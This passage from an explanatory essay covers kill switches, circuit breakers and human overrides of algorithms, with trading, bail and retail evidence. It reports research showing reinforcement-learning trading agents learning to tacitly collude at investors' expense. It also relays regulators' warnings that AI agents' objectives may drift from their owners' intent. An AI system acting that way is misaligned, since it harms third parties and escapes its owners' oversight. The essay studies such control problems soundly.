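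These findings are fairly reassuring about limits on orders, but less so about emergencies, when staff need to know who may act and what each control does. The FCA published no findings on whether the firms' kill functions worked.

### Changes in 2026 and trading agents

In February 2026, ESMA issued guidance that addresses several of the faults at Knight and Citigroup. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is not binding, but national regulators are likely to use it when they inspect firms. It advises that:

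- Traders should not be able to override a hard block on their own, or get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.
- Overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as typing the order again, and several soft warnings at once should alert the monitoring staff.
- When a program splits an order, the firm should check the running total of the smaller orders against the original. This would have caught Knight's fault.
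- A firm that uses someone else's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

The last point matters for firms that rent an AI model from another company. ESMA treats any set of computerised instructions as an algorithm if it automatically sets at least one feature of an order, such as price or size. This presumably includes a trading agent built on a language model.

For such an agent, it matters where the controls are. The FCA found that many firms check orders on an internal server, which blocks any that break a limit. This works regardless of which program produced the order or what that program is trying to achieve, much like the small, verified component that Carey recommends for shutting down an AI system. But it works only for orders that pass through the server. An agent with login details for an account at another broker could also trade there, and the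 firm's kill switch would not stop those orders.

ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to an AI system can add up to a major untested change. It suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after they retrain a machine-learning component or alter the kill switch's logic. Like the changes alleged at Two Sigma, gradual drift may never cause a day bad enough for anyone to stop the program.

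### Which faults does a firm's stop catch?

How well an off switch protects the firm depends heavily on how fast the losses come. In the earlier trading example, someone enters the volatility as 1% instead of 2%, and the program buys $4 million of an asset instead of $1 million. Suppose the firm stops the program whenever it loses $50,000 in a day. If daily returns follow a bell curve, the correct position would lose that much about one day in 180, and the mistaken one about one day in four. The firm would probably stop the program within a week or two, though it might blame bad luck and restart it. A $2 million position limit would catch the error before the first trade.

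Neither limit would catch a fault that costs the firm nothing. The objective in that example leaves out other traders' losses, and so does a limit based on the firm's own losses. On the morning of Knight's failure, the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. If the same trades had made money for Knight, its loss limits would not have stopped them.

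The EU's rules partly address this by requiring firms to watch for signs of disorderly trading as well as for their own losses. But a firm sees only its own orders and public prices. Citigroup's monitoring desk saw the market falling and looked elsewhere for the cause.

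## Who can stop trading systems when the harm falls on the market?

Knight Capital and Citigroup had a strong reason to stop their programs, because each minute cost them money. A trading system can also do what its owner asked while most of the harm falls on other people. The owner's kill switch still works, but the owner has little reason to press it and may not know that anything is wrong.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

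On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The market recovered most of the loss within the hour.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. It traces the crash to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The trade was worth $4.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street 'flash crash,' report finds* (2010), and Mother Jones (2010) named the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial, a Kansas firm. At 2:32 p.m. the firm started a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume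 traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

The program used volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. Volume is a good proxy when buyers plan to keep what they buy. But many of the buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, who soon resold the contracts. This raised volume, and the program responded by selling more.

A small calculation shows how badly this can go. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and fast traders resell each of the program's contracts k times within the minute. The program's sales per minute, S, then settle where

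S = 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + k) × S]

If nobody resells, S is about 990. With five resales it is about 1,960, and with ten it is 90,000, which is more than the whole order. Above roughly 10.1 resales, the program's sales never stop growing. The same 9% rule can be harmless or disastrous depending on what other firms' programs do, which the seller's program did not measure.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes the fall minute by minute. Between 2:41 and 2:44, selling by the program, the fast traders and others pushed the futures down about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, so share prices fell too. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, the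 program would have had to sell another 5,000 contracts in response to the total volume in those seconds.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini market, paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Nobody had stopped the seller's program, which kept selling as prices rose. The pause was too short for anyone to work out who was selling or why, but it gave other firms' programs time to place buy orders.

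The pause covered only the futures. By then, many firms had suspended their own automated trading in shares, and with so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. The CFTC and SEC counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, which a firm cannot do with its own kill switch.

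### How far was the seller to blame?

Waddell & Reed said its sales were only about 1% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day, and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. It also believed that about 250 firms had been trading the E-Mini during the sell-off, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Comparing its sales with the whole day's volume is a weak defence, because the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the crash produced much of that day's volume.

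High-frequency traders could not have absorbed the sale. The 16 busiest accounts rarely held more than 3,000 contracts between them, and they traded on 6 May much as they had on the days before.

In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". News of Europe's debt troubles had unsettled markets all day, and buyers were already scarce by mid-afternoon, but Chilton also wrote that markets went into shock when the sale began. According to Encyclopedia.pub, American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with fraud and market manipulation in 2015. He had placed orders for thousands of E-Mini contracts shortly before the crash. The charges included spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one plans to cancel.

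Stopping the selling program at 2:40 would probably have made the crash smaller, even if the program was only one of several causes. Waddell & Reed was the only firm that could have stopped it, and even afterwards it saw nothing disruptive in its trades.

### Algorithms that learn not to compete

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) find that trading algorithms can learn to hold back from competing with each other, at other investors' expense, even though nobody has told them to and they never communicate. Unlike a crash, this harm gives people no sign that something has gone wrong.

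Their simulated market contains a few speculators who know what an asset is really worth. It also has "noise traders", who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore news and simply buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders, without knowing who placed them. Each speculator earns

(true value − price) × quantity bought

so it wants to buy a lot of an underpriced asset, but its buying raises the price.

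In a simplified version with two speculators, suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its price, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Only B holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

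Both trading systems earn more when they both buy less, but each could gain for one round by buying more. When they buy less, the price ends up further below the true value, so the people who sell to them lose money.

In the experiments, each speculator is a Q-learning algorithm, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate of how much each order size is worth in each situation, and after every round it updates the one it has just used:

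new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × value of the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience and ρ is the weight on the future. The algorithm has no model of its rivals. It usually picks the order with the highest estimate and sometimes picks one at random, though less often as training goes on.

Dou and colleagues find that such algorithms come to hold back in two ways. One arises in markets with little random trading, where the previous price reveals whether everyone held back. The algorithms all start out trading aggressively, and their profits decline. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that small orders do better after a modest price move. Once they all act on this, price moves stay modest, so they keep holding back. After a large move, aggressive trading still looks best, so they all return to it for a while. This works as a punishment,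 although no one designed it as one. In the table, A gains $2,250 by trading aggressively while B holds back, but loses $2,000 in every later round if B competes from then on. Holding back is therefore better for A if it values the next round's profit at more than about 53% of this round's.

When random trading is heavy, prices reveal too little for punishment to work. The algorithms still hold back, because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose B is competing, so that A's large order earns $16,000 on average and a small one $15,000. Random trading moves the profit on the large order up or down by $40,000. If α is 0.1 and we ignore future rounds, one unlucky round lowers A's estimate for the large order from $16,000 to $12,000. A then switches to small orders and, once it has stopped experimenting, never tries the large order again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky round raises the estimate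 to $20,000, but A keeps using the large order, so later results correct the error. Random trading affects the profit on small orders less, so the algorithms are less likely to abandon them. The researchers call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence".

Both routes raised the algorithms' profits above the competitive level across a wide range of settings. Both also made the market less liquid and left prices further from true values. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (Cont and Xiong, 2024) reports a similar result for market makers trained by a more advanced method. The gap between their buying and selling prices settled above the competitive level.

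The financial writer Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers deny there is one. They define the term by its results, and acknowledge that some economists would not count the "stupidity" route as collusion. The choice of word matters legally, because courts applying competition law look for communication or shared intent, but it doesn't change the worse price an investor gets.

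A more serious doubt is whether this happens outside simulations. Real markets have more participants, and their algorithms vary more and change more often. Dou and colleagues note that leading hedge funds are adopting AI for trading and that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, but neither fact shows that real algorithms have stopped competing.

### Why no owner would press the switch

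An owner whose algorithm had learned to hold back would see steady profits, no unusual orders and no tripped loss limits. Staff would probably credit the profits to a good forecasting model, since they cannot see what rival firms know or how much those firms could have bought.

Even an owner who suspected that its algorithm was colluding would gain little by intervening. A firm that made its algorithm compete would earn more for a round or so, then less if the other firms began competing too. Switching the algorithm off would give up all the profit and might make things worse for everyone else, because collusion in the simulations grew stronger as the number of informed speculators fell.

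Uncertainty about the objective would not help either if the algorithm deferred only to its owner. In the off-switch game, the machine waits because the person may object, but here that person is the owner, who does not object. The investors who would object, like the politician in the angry post, are not part of the game.

### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has begun to consider who could act in such cases. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, its deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that AI agents could worsen a crisis if they respond to the same triggers in the same way, especially if their objectives drift from what their owners or public policy intended.

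Suppose that 20 funds hold the same asset, and that each fund's sale would lower the price by 0.3%. Bad news lowers the price by 3%. If every fund's agent is set to sell after a 3% fall, the price drops by another 6%, even though each sale could be within its firm's limits. If the agents are instead set to sell at falls of 3%, 4% and so on up to 22%, only the first one sells, and the price stops at 3.3% down. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that a market can produce sensible prices from naive traders if their errors are independent, but that agents running on the same underlying model may share their errors.

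Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do "is unlikely to be realistic". This is hard to dispute for fast trading, where orders must be executed with little delay. Human approval would not prevent herding anyway, since 20 traders who each see only their own fund might all approve the sale.

She raised two other possibilities. One is to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives, which applies the better-objective remedy to the whole market. The other is to use guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented both as subjects for research and did not propose a rule.

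A market-wide kill switch for AI agents would need to distinguish their orders from everyone else's. EU rules already require firms to know which algorithm is behind each order, so that may be feasible. The greater danger is that the switch would remove buyers as well as sellers. In the 2010 flash crash, shares fell furthest after many firms had turned off their trading programs.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, returned to the subject in November. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) accepts that agents can destabilise markets even when each one does what its owner intended. It calls for firms to improve their own controls, including human involvement, and for an assessment of whether system-level safeguards are adequate. It does not mention a market-wide kill switch. Jonathan Hall, a committee member, warned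 in 2024 that an unconstrained profit-maximising objective could lead to collusion (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). He repeated the warning this November, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

The committee judges that important financial functions still make limited use of such agents. A survey published in October supports this. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, while 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe only the 105 firms that gave full answers, not the whole sector. The survey also covers all of financial services, so it gives little information about trading, where a few large firms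 could affect the market more than a hundred small ones.

A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed in a letter published in April, citing its tests and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The main simulation is BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank runs with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. It puts agents built on large language models in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compares their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The project, which is still under way, aims to learn what makes the agents act alike and what might prevent it. Because it studies how agents divide money between assets, it should reveal more about herding than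 about a crash that unfolds in seconds.

### Circuit breakers as a public override

Exchanges can already override trading systems without their owners' consent. A circuit breaker pauses trading in a security, or in a whole market, when the price moves too far too fast. The exchange does not need to know who caused the move or what their programs' objectives were, so the pause works equally well against a typing error, a faulty program and a panic. The best evidence for circuit breakers is the CME's five-second pause, after which prices recovered, although they might have recovered without it.

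The prospect of a halt can also make people sell sooner. Suppose a fund must raise cash today. Selling in a hurry would cost it 0.5%, and failing to sell before the market closes would cost it 4%. The fund should hurry if it thinks the chance of an early close is above

0.5 ÷ 4 = 12.5%

As the price nears the threshold, more funds sell. This pushes the price closer still and gives other funds a reason to sell sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect.

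The best-known example is China's circuit breaker, which took effect on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the country's main share index, the CSI 300, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell through both thresholds on the first day, reaching the second within minutes of trading resuming. The same thing happened on 7 January, after less than 15 minutes of actual trading, and the regulator suspended the rule that night. It said the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the falls, but that some investors had sold early as the threshold approached.

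The episode doesn't show how large the effect was, because many people wanted to sell anyway. China's economy was slowing, its currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The design probably made matters worse. The thresholds for pausing and closing the market were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell quickly.

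American exchanges use wider thresholds. They pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the index reached the first threshold on four days and never reached the second. The pauses did not set off a rush like China's, but on three of the four days the index still closed below the level at which trading had paused.

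Studies of price limits on individual shares also disagree. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay found in 2003 that prices on Taiwan's exchange sped up as they approached the upper daily limit, with weaker signs of this at the lower one. Abad and Pascual found no such effect in a 2007 study of the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit starts a short auction and normal trading stops for only a few minutes. Together with the American record, this suggests that sellers fear being locked in more than a brief pause.

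Pausing trading in single securities causes a different problem. American regulators introduced these pauses after 2010, and on 24 August 2015 there were more than 1,200 of them, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders could not price a fund properly while trading was halted in some of the shares it held, and the prices of many funds diverged from the value of their holdings. Encyclopedia.pub describes the new rules as inadequate that day.

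A circuit breaker would not stop the algorithms that Dou and colleagues trained, because they make prices move too little. In the table, the price rises by $6 when it should rise by $8. Once the true values were known, a regulator with access to every firm's orders might notice that informed firms had all bought less than they profitably could. Pausing the market would not help, because the algorithms would resume the same behaviour when it reopened. The regulator would need the power to make firms retrain or replace the algorithms, and it might struggle to show any wrongdoing under current law.

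## Do people who override algorithms improve the outcome?

An exchange can pause trading without deciding whose program is at fault, but most overrides depend on a person judging that the machine has got a particular case wrong. They help only if that person is right often enough. In the off-switch game, even a small rate of human error can remove a confident machine's incentive to defer to a person. Researchers have measured how well people do in courts, shops and banks where an algorithm proposes a decision and a person can change it.

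### Judges who depart from the algorithm

The most careful of these studies, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

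A strict judge will usually see less misconduct than a lenient one, even if she is no better at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at that judge's release rate

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. If she had instead released the 80 defendants the algorithm scored as lowest risk, and only 14 had committed misconduct, the rate would have been 17.5%, so her overrides raised it by 2.5 percentage points.

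Nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate their behavior from the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

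The better judges had about the same experience and politics as the others, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants whose records looked similar. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a city to reliably identify the better ones and let only them override the algorithm.

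### Shops, banks and laboratories

In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), merchants at a car-parts retailer significantly reduced profit when they changed a data-driven tool's decisions. But they did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had less history to learn from.

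At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets discounts and managers can deepen them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked some of the managers' changes. The first covered 32,000 products and blocked only changes that a company forecast rated as poor, which raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products and blocked every change in the treatment group, which lowered revenue but did not significantly change profits. Changes that the forecast rated highly had been increasing profits, so a company could block the worst overrides and keep the rest.

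In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender whose loan officers have the final say over an AI system's recommendations. The officers' changes improved profit on 52% of the loans they approved in 2024, but on average the changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The sample leaves out applications that the officers refused, so it cannot show whether those refusals were right.

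Most laboratory work points the same way. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Two tasks from one set of experiments show how the result depends on who is better to begin with:

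| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Across all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, people and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, when the people were better than the AI at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, overrides have probably become less useful since 2023, because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks.

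Giving a person the final say can improve the outcome. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), bankers at a large German savings bank revised an AI system's investment advice without lowering its average quality. Customers were better off because they followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved. Based on a follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues attributed this to emotional trust in the banker, so customers might follow bad advice just as readily.

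### Why people get overrides wrong

People are less tolerant of an algorithm's mistakes than of a person's, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Someone who sees a program make one bad recommendation may then reject several good ones.

They also react to events that carry little information. In the bail study, the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. These judges also gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address.

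Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner. The officers also did worse when they had personal ties to the borrower and on Friday afternoons, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target. Complicated applications hurt their performance more than tiredness did.

People can also make the opposite mistake and approve whatever the machine proposes. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which recruiters with a very good AI system began to "fall asleep at the wheel" and screened résumés less well. The Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings without scrolling through them had probably developed a similar habit.

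Following an algorithm's recommendation can also protect people from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if the defendant reoffended. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct barely changed.

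Prompting people to question an algorithm's recommendations may help. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. By contrast, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer.

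### When overrides help

Overrides that improve the outcome mostly use information the algorithm lacked. Loan officers added more value when their notes covered matters such as a borrower's supply chain or the reason for a lawsuit. Zalando's managers follow fashion trends that are not yet in the sales data, but they lose some of this advantage by setting the same discount in every country.

One randomised trial is harder to explain in this way. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave half of a group of lenders a slider to adjust a machine's credit score. According to Chen and colleagues, those lenders reduced their credit risk more than the others. But *Technology is changing lending*, a discussion of the trial, points out that the extra changes mostly concerned newer clients, whom the lenders had had little time to get to know. The slider may simply have made the lenders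 more attentive.

People can also catch errors so large that spotting them takes no expertise. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, gives two examples. Pricing algorithms listed a textbook at $23 million, and another algorithm priced thousands of products at £0.01, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000.

A short study can easily miss the value of catching rare, large errors. Suppose a shop's staff make 1,000 overrides a year that lose £10 each, but once every five years they stop a £100,000 mistake. On average, the overrides save the shop a net £10,000 a year. But a one-year study would have an 80% chance of including no large mistake, in which case the overrides would appear to lose £10,000. The shop could keep most of the benefit by allowing overrides only for extreme prices, or by setting a minimum price in advance.

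### Fund managers and credit ratings

Evidence about fund managers who override their own models is much weaker, because funds disclose what they hold but not what their models recommended buying.

Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, built a model to forecast share prices and compared its forecasts with the holdings of American mutual funds. The 10% of funds whose holdings best matched the forecasts outperformed the 10% whose holdings matched them least by 2.4% to 3.0% a year, after adjusting for risk. But the managers did not have this model, so they could not have overridden it.

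Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, trained a model that correctly predicted 71% of managers' decisions to buy, sell or hold. The shares on which managers' decisions were hardest to predict later returned about 4.2% a year more than those on which they were easiest to predict. This may mean that managers add value when they depart from routine. That is consistent with the findings of Hu and colleagues, because a trade can be unusual for a manager and still agree with a good forecast.

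Northern Trust, an asset manager, attributes a third of the excess return on one of its quantitative strategies to its portfolio managers' decisions, according to Institutional Investor's *Did the Model Do Anything Stupid*. The figure comes from the firm itself, which sells the strategy.

Credit ratings provide more direct evidence, which is unfavourable to human overrides. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold in slices of differing risk. A leading rating agency often departed from its own model and made the top-rated slices 12.1% larger on average than the model implied. The securities with the largest adjustments later had the worst downgrades.

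### Overrides scored by the algorithm's own target

These studies mostly score an override by the result the algorithm was built to predict or improve, such as misconduct, profit or accuracy. This tests whether people predict better than the algorithm, but it shows little about whether they can tell that its objective is wrong.

Suppose that, in the ranking example, an editor moves the clinic note above the angry claim. A researcher who used the ranker's formula to judge the editor would record a loss of 0.42, the gap between the two scores. The ranker already puts the highest score first, so any change an editor makes for a reason the formula omits will look like a mistake.

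Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the judges' objectives are "well specified". They chose bail partly because the law in the jurisdiction they studied allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct when setting it. They got similar results when they counted only violent crime, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Their verdict on the judges is therefore convincing for the task the law sets, but the study cannot show whether that task is the right one. They note that sentencing is harder to study because judges may pursue several aims, and the algorithms usually predict only some of them.

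*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that a risk tool used in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but judges systematically departed from its advice. They may have thought that youth makes an offender less blameworthy, which a forecast of reoffending does not measure. If their decisions were evaluated only by reoffending, their leniency could look like poor prediction.

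But people who reject an algorithm's objective may replace it with a worse one, so an override can correct the objective only to the extent that the person's own aims are better. The same Virginia judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial gaps in pretrial release grew.

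At Zalando, blocking every override by managers reduced revenue but had no significant effect on profit. The overrides were therefore worth having mainly if the company valued sales for their own sake.

### Stopping or revising a whole system

Deciding whether to stop or revise a whole system is a different task from judging one defendant. The person deciding about a system can look at thousands of results, run experiments and take weeks to decide. But she gets little practice because such decisions are rare, and one mistake affects every case.

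A manager deciding whether to override a trading system may also have to judge whether it is broken or just unlucky. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on quantitative investing, describes a strategy that gains 2% on 55% of days and loses 2% on the rest. Suppose the market changes and the strategy now wins only half the time. Over 20 trading days, losing days would outnumber winning ones about 41% of the time, compared with about 25% if the strategy still worked. If the manager thought the two equally likely beforehand, a month with more losing days than winning ones should leave her with odds of only about five to three that the strategy is broken. She would need about 400 trading days to tell the difference by the usual standard of two standard errors.

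*Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market* (Greenblatt, 2012) compared clients who let Greenblatt's firm apply a stock-picking formula with clients who chose for themselves from the same list. Over two years, the first group's accounts gained 84.1% and the second's 59.4%, while the S&P 500 gained 62.7%. Many of those who chose for themselves had avoided shares with well-known problems, which often turned out to gain the most. Others had abandoned the strategy after a period of poor results. The best self-managed account belonged to someone who bought shares from the list and made no further changes.

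This is weak evidence that people stop sound systems too readily. The figures come from a firm that sells the formula, cover only two years, and compare clients who chose their own type of account. The clients were also retail investors, who may panic more easily than a professional risk team.

Managers at the Chinese lender revised a whole system for a reason its data did not contain. From 2021 to mid-2023, the lender's AI system decided every application alone. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the system could no longer charge risky borrowers more, and it rejected so many applicants that the business no longer grew as the managers wanted. They brought back loan officers, and the AI had recommended against 61% of the loans those officers approved in 2024. Chen and colleagues compare the officers' decisions with the AI's advice on each loan, but do not estimate whether the company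 did better overall than it would have under the old system.

Staff who worked on watch time at YouTube and angry reactions at Facebook also recognised that their companies' objectives were promoting the wrong things. Facebook's staff tested their fixes before launching them, whereas a judge cannot test a decision about a defendant before making it. These cases show that people can identify a wrong objective, but not how often they are right, because companies have less reason to publicise the times when staff objected to a sound objective.

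Researchers could measure that rate by giving reviewers a mix of systems with sound and deliberately faulty objectives and counting how often they stopped each kind. None of the studies described here does this. Until someone does, a company can reasonably use the evidence from courts and shops to limit who may override single decisions, but that evidence is little reason to give up the power to stop the whole system.

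## Do owners have reasons to keep control and to use it?

Even when people correctly judge that a system is doing harm, its owner may not stop it if stopping it would lose the owner money. An owner may want to be able to change its system without wanting to change it in a particular case. An owner may also act quickly to stop its own losses but let a system go on harming others.

### Keeping the power to intervene

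Owners have ordinary business reasons to keep their systems adjustable. A platform needs to be able to change its ranker to fix bugs, obey new laws and copy rivals' successful features. Trading firms need to replace strategies that stop working.

A firm can lose some control over its AI systems by depending on a supplier. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside companies supply 53% of the AI systems that matter most to the UK financial firms surveyed. Firms described many of their cloud providers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Such a firm can usually still turn a system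 off, but it will hesitate if it has no replacement.

### How much must an owner care about other people?

An extension of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four-attribute recommender, which is not in their paper, helps to answer this. As before, the optimiser raises advertising revenue (A) and engagement quality (B), eventually at the expense of diversity (C) and well-being (D). Suppose the owner now watches all four and stops the system where

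A + B + w × (C + D)

is greatest. Here w is what the owner loses, for whatever reason, when diversity or well-being falls by one unit. The feed again starts at (3, 3, 5, 5), which is worth 16 to people overall.

| w | A and B, each | C and D, each | A + B | Worth to people | Owner's gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 1/7 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 0.14 |
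| 1/4 | 6.86 | 1.71 | 13.7 | 17.1 | 0.44 |
| 1/2 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 12.6 | 19.0 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 5.86 |

If an owner's w is 1/7, people are exactly as well off as they were with the original feed. If w is lower, they would have been better off without the recommender.

The last column compares stopping the system with letting it run to the end, by the owner's standard. When w is 1/7, stopping gains the owner 0.14, or about 1% of what the feed is worth to it, while people gain 1.9. If watching the system costs the owner more than that 1%, it will let the system run. Doubling a small w roughly quadruples the owner's gain, so pressure on the owner can have little effect until it raises that gain above the cost of control.

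However, the owner gives up little in the first steps. At a w of 1/4, it loses only 3% of revenue and engagement, and people recover about half of what they would otherwise have lost. These proportions depend on the shape of the budget, and nobody has measured w for a real platform. But the example does not require the owner to be kind, because anything that makes the owner worse off when users or the public are worse off will raise w.

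### Users who leave

A platform loses revenue when people are annoyed enough to leave, but they can take longer to leave than a normal test lasts. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2018), Huang, Reiley and Riabov describe an experiment with nearly 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service. They kept each listener in one of nine groups for 21 months. The group with the most advertisements heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest.

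Listening time on Pandora fell steadily as the number of advertisements rose, and some people stopped listening. The effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found. An owner who relied on the shorter test would therefore underestimate w, at least for this kind of annoyance. But more advertisements also led some listeners to buy a subscription without them, so Pandora kept those listeners as customers.

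Google found a similar delay in its search advertising. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report in *Focusing on the Long-term* that people who see poor advertisements gradually learn to ignore them, while people who see better ones click more. Google used this research to halve the number of advertisements in its mobile search results. The researchers expected the change to increase revenue in the long run.

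Meta's data scientists reported in 2022 that Facebook had sent some users far fewer notifications. Those users visited less at first, but over the following year their visits recovered and they ended up using the app more. The results of Facebook's experiment with the quality terms in its ranking formula also reversed over time.

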